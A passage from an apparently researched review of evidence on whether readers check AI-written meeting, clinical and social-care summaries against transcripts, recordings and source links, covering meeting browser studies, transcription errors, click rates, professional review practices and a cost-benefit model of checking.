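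Participants trusted the AI less with the detailed, claim-by-claim version, at 3.68 out of 7 compared with 4.22. But they kept about as much of the AI's draft with either version, with average scores of 0.75 and 0.73 on a scale where 1 means no edits. So a survey showing that users trust a linked summary less wouldn't prove that they correct more of its mistakes. The reliance score is also based on how many words changed, so someone who corrected a single wrong date would seem to have relied on the draft almost completely. The study had no version without links, so it can't show how ordinary links affect trust.

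None of these experiments involved people who remembered the source. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people couldn't answer, and Martin-Boyle and colleagues excluded anyone who knew the papers well. Tom was in Priya's meeting and knows his numbers ruled out Friday, so he can reject the claim without a link. A colleague who vaguely remembers "Wednesday" might trust the timestamp over that memory or open the link to check, and no experiment shows which is more likely.

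People who attended a meeting also learn how accurate the tool is, because they can compare its summary with what they remember. This feedback is similar to Warren and colleagues revealing the right answer, and it should bring readers' trust closer to what the tool deserves. People who weren't there rarely get such feedback. The legal team, for example, might not learn that the summary was wrong until Friday passed without a draft. Neat timestamps may therefore influence absent readers more. These readers resemble Theta's users, who mostly didn't know the answer and did better when they opened a source.

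## Studies with meeting transcripts, audio and video

Researchers watched people search meeting records long before language models wrote the summaries. In the 2000s, several groups built "meeting browsers", programs that display a meeting's recording and transcript together and let the user jump between them. The software is obsolete, but its users' behaviour is still direct evidence because they had to choose, as readers of AI summaries do now, whether to believe the summary, read the transcript or play the recording.

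### Tracing one decision through four meetings

Murray, Kleinbauer and colleagues (2009), in *Extrinsic Summarization Evaluation*, gave 50 people a task called a decision audit. A team had designed a remote control over four recorded meetings. Each participant had 45 minutes to find out how the team decided to separate the commonly used functions from the rarely used ones, and to write a paragraph or two about the decision, the alternatives and why the team rejected them. The team had first considered two separate remotes, then a sliding compartment, then an on-screen menu, and it settled the details in the last meeting, so anyone who read only one of these discussions would have got the story wrong.

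The screen showed video of the four team members above the transcript, with a summary or a list of keywords beside it. Clicking a summary sentence took the user to the matching point in the transcript, much as a source link does. Ten people used each of five versions:

- 20 keywords for each meeting, which led to the places where they occurred
- extracts, meaning remarks that software had copied from a transcript typed by people
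- the same kind of extracts from a speech recognition transcript with a word error rate of about 39%
- summaries written by people
- summaries that software generated with the help of human labelling

In the human-written version, one sentence could link to several remarks that annotators had picked as evidence for it. The user could step through the remarks or choose one from a list. Such links would suit a decision like Priya's, which took three turns to make.

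Judges then counted how many important points each answer contained.

| Version | Important points in the answer | Minutes before writing began | Clicks on audio and video controls | "I had the tools necessary" (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 4.25 | 16.3 | 15.4 | 3.1 |
| Extracts, typed transcript | 7.2 | 13.9 | 14.4 | 4.3 |
| Extracts, speech recognition | 5.05 | 17.1 | 40.4 | 3.0 |
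| Human-written summary | 9.45 | 8.6 | 16.6 | 4.1 |
| Partly automatic summary | 7.4 | 10.2 | 20.6 | 3.5 |

People with the human-written summaries included more than twice as many points as people with keywords, which was the only statistically clear difference in the number of points. They also started writing in about half the time. Scores varied widely, even among people with the human-written summaries, some of whom found one or two points while others found 16 or 17.

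The click counts are the most useful result for anyone designing source links. People with the faulty transcript clicked the audio and video controls about 40 times each, compared with averages of 14 to 21 in the other groups. Clicks don't show how long anyone listened, but these participants were probably using the sound to work out what the transcript should have said. One of them complained that the only way to follow the discussion was to listen to all of it, and that there wasn't time.

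In the study by Murray and colleagues, the group with the typed transcript scored 7.2 points on average and the group with the faulty one scored 5.05, which is 30% lower. The difference was not statistically significant, and Murray and colleagues conclude that people can adapt to transcription errors. This is a generous reading, because with ten people in each group, a real loss of that size could easily fail to reach significance.

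Participants were also not very good at judging their own work. How strongly they agreed that they had completed the whole task correlated only moderately with their scores (0.39), and a fair number of low scorers rated themselves highly. Someone who has found four or five relevant remarks may not know that there are more. The same is true of a reader who opens the link to Priya's first line and stops there.

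The summaries contained no planted mistakes, and no group had a summary without links. The experiment therefore shows how people move between a summary, a transcript and a recording, but not whether links help them catch errors.

### Choosing between two statements

Another method from the same period comes much closer to measuring error detection. In *A Meeting Browser Evaluation Test* (2005), Wellner, Flynn and colleagues proposed having independent observers watch a recording and write down the facts they thought important. The observers turn each fact into a pair of statements, one true and one false. Test subjects then use a meeting browser to decide which statement in each pair is true, answering as many pairs as they can in a fixed time. A pair for Priya's meeting might be "Priya will send the draft on Wednesday" and "Priya will send the draft on Friday".

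The false statement in each pair closely resembles an unsupported claim in a summary. Because the experimenters know the right answer in advance, they avoid the disputes over what counts as an error that made the audits of AI scribes hard to compare. The test also measures speed and accuracy together, so a browser scores poorly if people using it answer accurately but very slowly.

*Comparing meeting browsers using a task-based evaluation method* (Popescu-Belis, 2009) reviewed results for five types of browser. People took 1.5 to 2 minutes per pair and chose correctly 70 to 80% of the time. They did somewhat worse with only the audio, or with a speech recognition transcript instead of a typed one.

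Those scores look better than they are, because guessing gives 50%. Suppose that people find the answer for a share *k* of the pairs and guess the rest:

accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*) / 2, so *k* = 2 × accuracy − 1

An accuracy of 70 to 80% then means that people really found the answer only 40 to 60% of the time. Checking was also slow. At 1.5 to 2 minutes per claim, a summary with 20 claims would take 30 to 40 minutes to check, which is longer than many meetings. But these users had to find the relevant passage themselves, and a good source link would remove most of that search.

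*Task-based evaluation of meeting browsers* (Popescu-Belis, Flynn and colleagues, 2008) found that people often used keyword search and that those who used queries tended to do better. Murray and colleagues saw this as a weakness of the test. Given the statement "Susan says the footstool is expensive", a user can search for "footstool" and read one line. Decisions that develop over several turns or meetings are harder to look up this way, so Murray and colleagues designed the decision audit.

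Seeing a pair of statements also differs from reading a summary because the pair shows what the mistake might be. A user who sees both "Friday" and "Wednesday" can search for each, while a reader of the AI summary sees only "Friday" and has no particular reason to doubt it. Researchers could fix this by showing each person only one statement from each pair, giving half of the readers a source link, and comparing the two groups' error detection rates and false alarms.

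### AI recaps of people's own meetings

The seven Microsoft employees who tried the prototype from Asthana and colleagues knew their material far better than the participants in these older tests. Each brought the transcript of a meeting they had attended a week or two before, though one had been driving during the meeting and only half listening. They thought aloud while using two AI recaps, one a list of highlights with the show-context feature and the other a set of chapters with notes that linked to the transcript. The researchers asked them to correct inaccurate notes, add missing ones and delete irrelevant ones.

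Participants went to the transcript mostly to understand a note, and sometimes discovered a problem while doing so. One person couldn't make sense of a highlight, expanded the context and remembered that a fault in Teams had stopped colleagues from seeing the slides. The participant then suspected that the AI had mixed up two parts of the conversation. Another opened the context for a task about a paper submission, but three utterances on either side were too few to show how the group had reached its decision. This participant wanted the whole transcript and a link to the video.

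Two of the seven participants used the show-context feature in the highlights view, and three others asked for the full transcript or the video. Five expanded the transcript in the chapter view. The paper's discussion section says that all seven looked up the original dialogue but doesn't give a breakdown. Four found the chapters easier to edit than the highlights because the surrounding notes helped them remember.

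Many of the participants' edits did not correct errors. Five people added context, such as a reminder that the speaker was showing something on screen. Three rewrote notes substantially, for instance to make a task easier to act on, and four moved less relevant notes to the end. They were more cautious about deleting. Three said they might delete a task because it was redundant, two because they had finished it, and two because it was inaccurate. Counting edits or deletions as errors caught would therefore be a poor measure of how well users check the notes.

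Participants could catch some errors without a link. Four noticed that the AI had used the wrong pronoun for them, a problem that was more common with non-Western names. Omissions were harder to catch, even for people who had attended the meeting. Four participants added a missing note or task, but three of them had to go back to the raw transcript to think of something to add. Six were comfortable adding or editing notes even when they were unsure or didn't clearly remember the meeting, so some of their changes may have introduced mistakes. The researchers didn't count the errors in the recaps, so we don't know what share the participants caught.

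*MeetSumAid* describes a more controlled test in which twenty people worked with transcripts of six real meetings, using either the MeetSumAid tool or a speech-to-text editor with ChatGPT summaries. MeetSumAid uses GPT-4o to divide the transcript into "micro-themes", short stretches of talk about one subject. Users can merge, split and edit these, and trace each one back to the original passage. The researchers report that the tool led to better summaries in less time, with less mental effort, and that users saw it as more reliable.

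None of these results shows how often people detected errors. People may have produced better summaries because they found mistakes in the AI's draft, or because the micro-themes helped them organise the material and cover more of it. Someone could improve a summary of Priya's meeting in several ways and still leave "Friday" in it. The tool also differed from the ordinary editor in many ways, including keyword highlighting and adjustable summary length, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of tracing a summary back to its source.

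### When people believe a faulty transcript

*ASR Satisficing* (Stark, Whittaker and Hirschberg, 2000) tested how people respond to errors in a transcript. Eight people used recordings and transcripts of broadcast news to summarise stories and judge which were relevant to a question. The transcripts had 100%, 84%, 69% or 50% of the words right.

With a perfect transcript, people gave up on reading and relied on the audio in two of 16 tasks. They did so in three of 16 at 84% accuracy, when about one word in six was wrong, but in 13 of 16 at 69%. The figure fell to ten of 16 at 50% accuracy, probably because there were so few tasks. People played 38 seconds of audio per task with the two more accurate transcripts and 52 seconds with the two less accurate ones.

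Participants' ratings reflected large differences in transcript quality well, but Stark and colleagues found participants "rather poor at distinguishing between accurate and somewhat inaccurate transcripts". This is possibly because readers expect broken grammar in transcribed speech and so don't notice when the software has caused it. Only half of the participants called even the perfect transcripts "very readable", and they complained of hesitations and unfinished sentences.

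Transcription errors at that time were often obvious. The researchers' own system turned "in a tizzy" into "in a to z", which a reader can see is wrong. Today's transcripts contain far fewer errors, so readers have less reason to play the audio. They are also less likely to notice when they should play it, because a mistake such as cetirizine for Cetraben, from the scribe census, fits the sentence.

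A small experiment from about 2008, reported in *Multimedia Retrieval in MultiMatch*, suggests that a faulty transcript can be worse than none. Carmichael, Clough and colleagues asked ten experienced staff at the Netherlands Institute for Sound and Vision to find the points in videos where someone spoke certain words. Half had a searchable speech recognition transcript for the first task, and the other half for the second.

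| | Software recognised the word correctly ("decoratie") | Software misheard the name ("Maria Callas") |
|---|---|---|
| With transcript | 17.6 seconds, no failures | 77.2 seconds, 4 of 5 failed |
| Without transcript | 43.5 seconds, no failures | 58.3 seconds, 1 of 5 failed |

The transcript cut search time by more than half when it was correct, but when it had the name wrong, most people using it never found the name. People without a transcript listened through the soundtrack, as they normally would. Those with one searched for "Maria Callas", found nothing and were reluctant to listen systematically, apparently because earlier transcript searches had gone well. With five people in each condition and a single misheard name, the exact rates are unreliable, and the 90% failure rate in the paper's text doesn't match its table. The same problem could still plausibly occur with meeting transcripts.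 A manager checking whether a client came up might search for the client's name, get no results and conclude that nobody mentioned them.

People play the audio when doing so is quick and clearly worthwhile. Murray and colleagues describe a field study of SCANMail, an early system that transcribed voicemail. When users viewed a transcript, they skipped the audio only 24% of the time, and 57% of playbacks began with a click inside the transcript. But voicemails last seconds and those transcripts were visibly rough, so these figures are a poor guide to how often people would play part of an hour-long meeting with a clean transcript.

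### What only the recording can settle

The simplest case is a wrongly transcribed word. If Priya had said "Thursday" and the software had written "Friday", a careful reader who followed the link to the transcript would only become more confident in the wrong day.

Wrong speaker labels can also make a linked passage appear to confirm an error in the summary. If Priya offers to do a task and the software labels her words as Tom's, the summary will give Tom the task, and the linked passage will show his name beside the offer. Someone who knows their voices could correct this by listening for a few seconds, but a stranger might need the video to see whose lips are moving. Even the video may not be enough if several people share a room and the camera is far away.

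Tone can change what a remark commits someone to. "Then let's say Wednesday" reads the same in a transcript whether it was a firm promise or a tired suggestion. Transcripts capture even less of gestures and slides. In the study by Asthana and colleagues, one participant tried to follow an answer that referred to a slide, but the recap gave access to neither the slide nor the video.

There is little direct evidence on the value of seeing people's faces. In *ReliveMeet*, Hu, Marquardt and colleagues (2026) tested two recaps on 12 employees of a large technology company. One was a comic-style storyboard with pictures of the speakers and short quotes, and the other was a chat assistant. Both linked to the video. Participants had three minutes to review a seven-minute meeting they hadn't attended, then answered questions about it.

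Participants said that the pictures, especially the facial expressions, helped them understand the text, and some felt no need to open the video. They were also more comfortable finding specific moments with the storyboard (a median of 5 out of 5) than with the chat assistant (3.5). However, two people had trouble following the order of events, including who had first made a suggestion. Another noticed that the storyboard skipped an exchange between two speakers and suspected that it mattered. Readers could use links to the video to check the order of events and find what was skipped, but only if they realise that something may be wrong or missing.

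A language model wrote the scripts for these meetings, so the study can't show whether real expressions would change how people interpret a summary. It also measured confidence and ease of use, and included no planted errors for people to find.

Recordings also have drawbacks. Asthana and colleagues cite earlier work by Whittaker and colleagues in which people found audio and video distracting and preferred to skim the transcript. They then missed the larger picture of the meeting and were overconfident about what they remembered. It seems sensible to use the recording for short, specific checks, if the organisation hasn't deleted it.

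### Choosing which passages to replay

Since readers can't tell from a transcript alone which words the software transcribed wrongly, a tool could mark the doubtful ones. Karbalaie, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review*, ran eight speech recognition systems on the same recordings and looked for words where the systems disagreed. The idea is that different systems tend to make different mistakes, so a word that all eight transcribe the same way is probably right.

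The recordings were 50 clips from medical education videos, a little over eight hours in total. Software lined up the eight transcripts word by word and counted how many systems agreed at each position. A biomedical engineer then listened to the clips and produced corrected transcripts. About 4,900 of the roughly 76,700 words were wrong. The table shows what would happen if a tool flagged every word on which no more than a given number of systems agreed. The two figures marked with an asterisk are calculated from the paper's other results.

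| Flag a word if at most this many systems agree | Share of words flagged | Share of errors caught | Share of flagged words that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 8 | 2.8% | 25%* | 56% |
| 5 of 8 | 18.1% | 81.9% | 29%* |
| 6 of 8 | 28.6% | 93.7% | 21% |

At the speaking rate in these clips, an hour of talk contains about 9,500 words. The strictest setting would flag around 270 of them and miss three-quarters of the errors. The loosest would catch nearly all of the errors but flag about 2,700 words, which is too many to replay when checking the minutes of a meeting, and roughly four out of five of them would have been transcribed correctly. A more practical tool might show flags only in passages that the summary links to, and perhaps only on names, numbers and dates, though Karbalaie and colleagues didn't test this.

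The choice of systems affects these numbers too. Two of the eight were older models, included deliberately, and they often disagreed with the rest. Replacing them with better ones would probably reduce the false alarms. But better systems might also make more of the same mistakes as each other, which disagreement can't reveal. In this test, all eight agreed on the wrong word 78 times, or 1.6% of the errors.

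That share could be higher in a real meeting. Each clip had one person giving a prepared talk in fairly clean audio, whereas people in meetings interrupt each other and sit at different distances from the microphone. The engineer worked alone and sometimes consulted the systems' majority version, which may have hidden a few shared errors. Because the method compares words, it would not detect that Priya's offer was attributed to Tom.

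Carmichael and colleagues suggested a simpler approach for readers who know what they're looking for. Their software searches the transcript for words that sound like the search term, and it found two places where the original system had mistranscribed "Maria Callas". In a test on documents containing 2,083 words, it wrongly flagged 75 and missed nine real cases. A meeting tool could run this search when a name returns no results, and offer to play the closest matches.

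## Whether people open the links and check in practice

The legal team reads the summary between other tasks and can ignore the link beside it. Nobody asks them to judge whether Priya's Friday deadline is right. Experiments that require participants to judge every answer are a poor guide to what people do in this position. Google searches are a better guide, because an AI-written summary with links to its sources often appears above the ordinary results, and nobody tells the searcher to check it.

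### What web users click

In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages That Produce an AI Overview*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, using software the participants had installed to record the pages they visited. The participants belonged to a panel chosen to represent the population. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary. People clicked on a source cited in the Overview in 1% of visits to results pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of these visits, compared with 15% when there was no Overview.

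The panel made 91,121 visits to Google search pages. If 18% of those visits showed an AI Overview, and people clicked a cited source in 1% of those, that makes about 160 clicks on cited sources. The study included 647 Google users, so most of them can't have opened a cited source that month.

The count probably misses some clicks, because it covers only the first three sources in each Overview and because the researchers collected the Overviews in April, when Google may have been citing different pages from those it cited in March. Even if the true rate were several times higher, it would still be low.

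The 12 undergraduates in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* had more reason to check the references. The researchers asked them to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, but told them nothing about the references. Even so, ChatGPT had the highest rates of any chatbot at only about 22% for hovering over references and 12% for clicking on them. It isn't clear whether these are shares of references or of answers, which matters because ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer. If they are shares of references, 12% would be about one click per answer. Participants were mostly satisfied with the answers, including answers from chatbots with poor references.

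In Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants asked their own questions and hovered over a citation in about a tenth of the answers that had one. Hovering takes less effort than clicking, so more people would probably look at the source passage if a meeting tool showed it on hover than if they had to click a link.

Even excellent links help little if readers rarely open them. In the earlier example, opening a link raised the chance of catching an error from 10% to 70%. If readers opened only 1% of the links, they would catch an average of 10.6% of errors, barely more than without links.

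### Why signing a record is different

Someone searching the web usually wants an answer that is good enough, and can stop once they find one. Social workers have a much stronger reason to check an AI-written record, because they become responsible for it when they approve it, and a false sentence could affect a decision about a child.

Professionals can also check a record without opening a link. The social worker took part in the conversation and can compare the record with memory, just as Priya could change "Friday" to "Wednesday" without opening anything. So even if professionals rarely open the links, they may still be checking carefully. The legal team did not take part in the conversation, so it can check the deadline only by opening the link or asking someone.

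Routine may make clinicians check less carefully. A clinician who reviews AI notes all day will find most sentences correct, and each review that turns up no errors gives them less reason to look hard at the next one.

Web clicks are therefore weak evidence of whether doctors and social workers open the links, but they may be a fair guide to whether colleagues who receive a meeting summary by email do. Those colleagues have no duty to check the summary, often want only one fact from it, and may not have been at the meeting.

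### How social workers check

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that researches the effects of data and AI on society, interviewed social workers about AI scribes for a report published in February 2026. Oliver Bruff, one of its researchers, described the findings in the CELCIS webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* Most of the 39 interviews were with social workers in England and Scotland who had used the tools, and the rest were with senior managers and experts from industry and universities. The research covered 17 local authorities.

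Some social workers described checking as a two-minute read for glaring errors before they pasted the text into the council's system. Others checked the record line by line, which took so long that the AI saved them no time. CASCAIDr (2026), a social care advice organisation, writes in its summary of the report that careful checking takes an hour. Parker (2026), the institute's associate director, writes in *Scribe and prejudice?* that some people spent hours checking.

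Two minutes is enough time to read a summary but not the transcript behind it. An hour of talk can run to 9,500 words, which take about 40 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Someone who finishes checking in two minutes must be relying mostly on memory, and if the record contains 20 claims, they have six seconds for each. Even the people who checked slowly may have relied on memory, since Bruff describes them as making sure the text reflected their experience of talking to the child. Accounts of the interviews don't show how many people opened the transcript.

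While checking, one social worker found that the AI had recorded signs of suicidal thinking when the client had never mentioned suicide, according to Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*. But another interviewee had seen wrong names and irrelevant talk about somebody's cat in a child's file after a colleague failed to proofread it properly.

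None of the professionals told the researchers that AI errors had reached their own records, because they felt confident that they caught them. Yet they saw what looked like AI errors in their colleagues' records. People can't report mistakes they missed, so professionals' accounts of their own checking probably make it sound better than it is. Colleagues will miss some errors too, because a plausible wrong date doesn't look odd the way an out-of-place mention of a cat does. Parker adds that slight but persistent gender bias in summaries may be harder to spot than a false statement.

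These interviews show that checking varies, but they don't measure how often it fails. Bruff says it is hard to establish how often errors occur because councils' own evaluations tend to measure time saved instead of the quality of records. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* reports that the institute called current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch". Professional Social Work Magazine reports that one manager wanted to test whether the tools would let social workers make two home visits a day instead of one. If councils fill the saved time with more visits, staff will have less of that time for checking. Parker argues that employers should protect some of it for review.

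Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland has tried to make checking part of the job. Stephen Morgan, who runs its social work services, told the CELCIS webinar that staff must edit every AI-written note and take ownership of it. Managers then check that records are personal to the child and don't look as though AI wrote them. A manager who wasn't in the room can judge whether a record sounds personal, but would need the transcript or recording to judge whether it is accurate, so if a worker missed a wrong date in a natural-sounding note, the manager could miss it too.

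### Who is responsible for a missed error

Social workers generally accepted that correcting the AI's text was part of their professional duty. The institute warned that they could face professional or legal consequences for errors they miss. Bruff asked whether they alone should be blamed for errors that come from a technology company's model, and the institute called for clearer rules on accountability.

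The social worker who had the conversation is best placed to notice that a record mentions suicidal thoughts nobody expressed. But if the software describes women's needs as slightly less serious than men's, the pattern may not be visible in any single record, though a council or toolmaker could find it by comparing hundreds. It makes sense to hold social workers responsible for errors a careful reader could catch, and the organisations that build and buy the tools responsible for errors that only testing can reveal.

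### One invented splint

The interviews relied on what people said about their own checking. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, observed what six emergency physicians did to AI drafts. The physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases at a hospital in Seoul, first by hand and then, after an hour's break, by editing drafts from a small language model. The researchers audited the drafts and found one fabrication, a record of a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced one left it in.

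The result is encouraging, but one error can't establish a detection rate. Even if the six were a random sample of physicians, the true rate for this error could be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. The conditions also made the error easier to catch. The physicians had written up the same cases earlier, so the facts were fresh, and the AI had worked from written records, which are much quicker to compare with a note than an hour of conversation.

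The physicians took a median of 32 seconds to edit a draft, compared with 69.5 seconds to write a note by hand. A quick review can therefore catch a procedure that never happened, at least when the reviewer knows the case. But editing may not have made the notes better overall. Three other physicians, who didn't know which notes were which, rated the untouched drafts slightly higher than the edited versions for correctness (4.45 vs. 4.38 out of 5) and completeness (4.34 vs. 4.23). These differences were no longer significant when Song and colleagues counted only the first time each evaluator saw a case. Editing did make the notes more concise.

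The audit also found omissions in six drafts. Of the physicians' 36 handwritten notes for those cases, 21 left out the same item as the draft, so it may not have been important. The researchers didn't report how often the physicians restored the missing items while editing, so the study can't show whether review catches omissions.

### Official guidance relies on the reviewer

Despite this thin evidence, health authorities rely heavily on clinicians to review the AI's text. Atiku (2026), in *Regulating the drafting fiction*, analysed 74 English-language documents from governments, regulators and health organisations. Thirteen dealt directly with AI scribes, and the rest covered related matters such as medical devices and privacy. In the 13, the clinician's check is the main safeguard against AI errors. Atiku calls this arrangement a "drafting fiction", by analogy with a legal fiction. Everyone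 treats the AI's text as provisional until a clinician approves it, and approval turns it into a professional record.

The guidance describes the errors clinicians should look for more clearly than it explains how to find them. An Australian safety agency warns of invented diagnoses and of "medication" confused with "mediation", and a Welsh health board warns of "does" turning into "does not". But few of the documents specify how long a careful review should take. Atiku criticises professional standards for requiring clinicians to verify notes without saying whether to check them against memory, the transcript or the audio. That choice affects which errors clinicians can catch, because a misheard drug name looks correct in the transcript.

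Ontario's privacy commissioner asks for software that flags unreviewed notes and blocks their disclosure until someone has verified them. This stops notes from skipping review entirely, but the software can't tell a careful review from a single click.

Privacy rules also make that first review more important. NHS Scotland wants scribes to delete patient data from clinical sessions automatically unless there is a legal or operational need to keep it. Under guidance in the Canadian province of Manitoba, users should set retention to 30 days. As with Dragon Copilot, the clinician who signs the note may then be the last person able to check it against its source.

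Atiku criticizes the conditions of review, not review itself, and the case for keeping clinicians in charge of it is strong. They may remember whether an examination took place, even if nobody mentioned it aloud. They can also notice that a note lacks a warning they gave, which no source link would reveal. AI judges miss most omissions, so they aren't ready to take over. The duty isn't new, since doctors have long signed letters that other people typed from dictation. But Atiku argues that AI differs because it can produce fluent, medically plausible errors that don't look like typing mistakes.

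The Ada interviews show how far practice can vary when professionals have little guidance on what a proper check involves. Atiku proposes that guidance should set out when to check against memory, the transcript or the audio, and that employers should protect time for checking. But a short note about a repeat prescription doesn't need the same scrutiny as the record of a child protection visit, and requiring a fixed number of minutes could turn review into a formality. Guidance could instead require a check against the source for a few kinds of claim, such as doses, names and deadlines, and leave the rest to professional judgement.

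One person coded all the documents in Atiku's analysis, and the search was selective. An analysis of guidance also can't show whether clinicians check more or less carefully than the rules require.

### A promise that someone has checked

Review serves partly to reassure patients and families. In a leaflet quoted by Atiku, the Royal Devon hospital trust promises that clinicians will "always review the notes". Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools in social care?*, tested how much people care whether somebody has checked. They randomly assigned 1,127 carers to read one of three versions of a social care assessment. In one, the social worker took notes by hand. In another, an AI scribe wrote a summary and the social worker checked it. The third also had an AI summary but didn't mention a check.

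In the CELCIS webinar, Meers reported that ratings fell sharply on almost every measure when the scenario didn't mention a check. With the check, the AI version scored higher than handwritten notes on transparency and on providing enough information for a fair decision, but lower on privacy and on treating the person as more than a case.

The carers knew only that a check had taken place, not whether it was a two-minute skim or an hour's comparison with the recording, so their reassurance didn't depend on the quality of the check. Source links can reassure people in the same way even when nobody opens them.

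A compulsory review step doesn't guarantee careful review either. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) gave 63 people, mostly students and researchers, about 15 minutes with CoSLR, a tool that finds research papers and writes a report on them. The tool has three checkpoints where the user must approve a search, select papers or validate the report. Afterwards, participants rated how much they trusted the tool's summaries and reports "without additional human checking", from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Twenty-two (34.9%) chose 4 or 5, another 22 chose 3, and 19 chose 1 or 2.

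Islam and colleagues interpret the high ratings as willingness to accept unchecked text. That may go too far, because participants only gave ratings and didn't have to put their name to a finished review. They were also volunteers recruited through a university portal, LinkedIn and email, so the share giving high ratings could be quite different among professionals. People who trusted unchecked output more also tended to expect greater time savings (a correlation of 0.30). The researchers suspect that this partly reflects a general attitude to AI, but people who didn't plan to check would also expect to save more time. Some participants asked for clearer links between the report and the papers behind it, so at least some wanted to be able to check.

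### Observing review as it happens

Usage logs from AI scribes and meeting tools could provide more direct evidence. They can record whether a user opened the transcript or played the audio before approving a summary, and whether the user then changed the linked sentence. But opening the source is an imperfect measure of checking. The Microsoft employees who tested a meeting prototype mostly opened the transcript to understand a note, not to check it, and a doctor can correct a dose from memory without opening the transcript or audio.

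Researchers could get around this by checking approved notes against the recordings, then looking up what the reviewer did before signing. If most of the remaining errors were in sentences whose links nobody had opened, the priority would be getting people to open links. If reviewers had opened the links and still missed the errors, toolmakers would need to look at what the links display.

Atiku calls for studies of how clinicians verify notes and how often they spot errors under routine pressure. Researchers at the University of Oxford plan to observe how general practices use AI scribes, interview patients and clinicians, and compare doctors' own notes with AI-written ones. An observer could see a doctor hesitate over a sentence and correct it from memory, which would not show up in a log. But doctors may check more carefully than usual when a researcher is watching.

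## Usability studies and the trade-off between short and checkable summaries

Leaving a link unopened is often sensible, because checking takes time and most claims are right. Checking a claim pays when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the claim is wrong, *r* is the chance that a check would reveal the mistake, *L* is the loss if nobody catches it, and *c* is the effort of checking. *L* and *c* are easiest to compare when both are measured in time.

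Suppose a summary of a one-hour meeting contains 20 claims, and a reader with source links needs 30 seconds to check each one, or ten minutes for all of them. (The CSIRO participants who saw three short paragraphs took 33 seconds per correct judgement.) If one claim in 20 is wrong and a check reveals 70% of mistakes, checking a claim saves time on average when a mistake in it would waste more than 30 / (0.05 × 0.7) = 857 seconds, or about 14 minutes. A wrong deadline that wastes an hour of the legal team's time exceeds that threshold, but a slightly wrong account of why the meeting started late doesn't. If only six of the 20 claims could waste that much time, the reader should check only those six, which takes three minutes.

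Replaying the whole meeting takes an hour. Suppose it reveals 90% of the mistakes instead of 70%. If the summary contains one wrong claim on average, the reader spends 50 extra minutes to catch an average of 0.2 more mistakes, so the replay saves time only if a missed mistake would waste more than 50 / 0.2 = 250 minutes. The main reason to replay the meeting is that it also exposes omissions, which links can't do.

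A passage that takes longer to read can save more time overall if it exposes more errors. A box containing only Priya's first line might take five seconds to read and expose the Friday error one time in ten, while a longer passage might take 30 seconds and expose it eight times in ten. If there is a 5% chance of such an error and missing it would waste an hour, the average net saving is 13 seconds for the short box (0.05 × 0.1 × 3,600 − 5) and 114 seconds for the longer passage (0.05 × 0.8 × 3,600 − 30).

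Readers have to guess how likely a mistake is (*p*), and a link may change their guess. If a link cuts the time a check takes from two minutes to 30 seconds, checking becomes more attractive unless the link also makes the reader think a mistake is less than a quarter as likely as before. The person who could check is also often not the person a mistake would harm. For example, whoever sends out the summary saves 30 seconds by not checking Priya's deadline, but if the deadline is wrong, the legal team loses an afternoon.

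### How shortening makes checking harder

A summary could describe Priya's exchange with Tom in three sentences: Priya offered the draft by Friday if Tom's numbers were in, Tom said they wouldn't be ready before Monday, and Priya suggested Wednesday. Each sentence needs one link to one remark. A shorter summary might read "Legal will get the draft on Wednesday". This is correct, but it merges three remarks, so no single line of the transcript supports it. It also omits that the draft depends on Tom's numbers, so if they slip to Thursday, only readers of the longer summary will know that the draft is likely to be late.

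In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) measured this trade-off using answers to web, medical and other questions. GPT-4 built each answer by joining quotes from sources, then rewrote it in three ways: rewording it without removing anything, condensing it, and adding information. The researchers timed 31 paid annotators as they judged whether the linked quotes fully supported each sentence. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the paper's counts.

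| Version of the answer | Sentences | Links per linked sentence | Not fully supported | Only partly supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes | 1,381 | 1.19 | 9.7% | 2.5% |
| Reworded | 1,288 | 1.33 | 11.3% | 6.6% |
| Condensed | 776 | 1.90 | 14.8% | 9.9% |
| With added information | 907 | 1.75 | 23.8% | 12.3% |

Annotators found the condensed answers more useful than the quotes, but sentences took longer to check the more their wording differed from the source's. Rewording alone added more than 40% to the time per sentence, since a reader can no longer just match the words. The slowest sentences took about three times as long to check as quotes. They came from a separate system in which GPT-4 answered without sources and software found links afterwards. Checking times rose even among fully supported sentences, so faulty links don't explain the whole increase.

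Condensing may still save time overall. The condensed answers had 44% fewer sentences than the quoted ones, so checking a whole answer would be quicker unless each sentence took more than 1.8 times as long. The bigger problem is that more of the faulty sentences have partial support, which is harder to notice than a missing link, as in the insurance example from the legal depositions. The number of sentences without full support fell only slightly, from 134 in the quoted answers to 115 in the condensed ones, but the number with partial support rose from about 35 to 77.

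One condensed medical answer lost a condition, as Priya's summary did. A source says that people with diabetes will have a certain blood test at least twice a year, "or as often as he [the doctor] recommends", but the answer keeps only "at least twice a year". Its first sentence also merges three quotes, so a reader has to open three links to check it.

The annotators had instructions to check, and Worledge and colleagues didn't test whether the citations helped anyone notice invented claims. But their suggestion to quote the important parts and condense the rest would suit meetings. A summary could give most of the discussion in a few sentences but quote the remarks that set the deadline, including the one about Tom's numbers.

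### Designs that people like and designs that help them check

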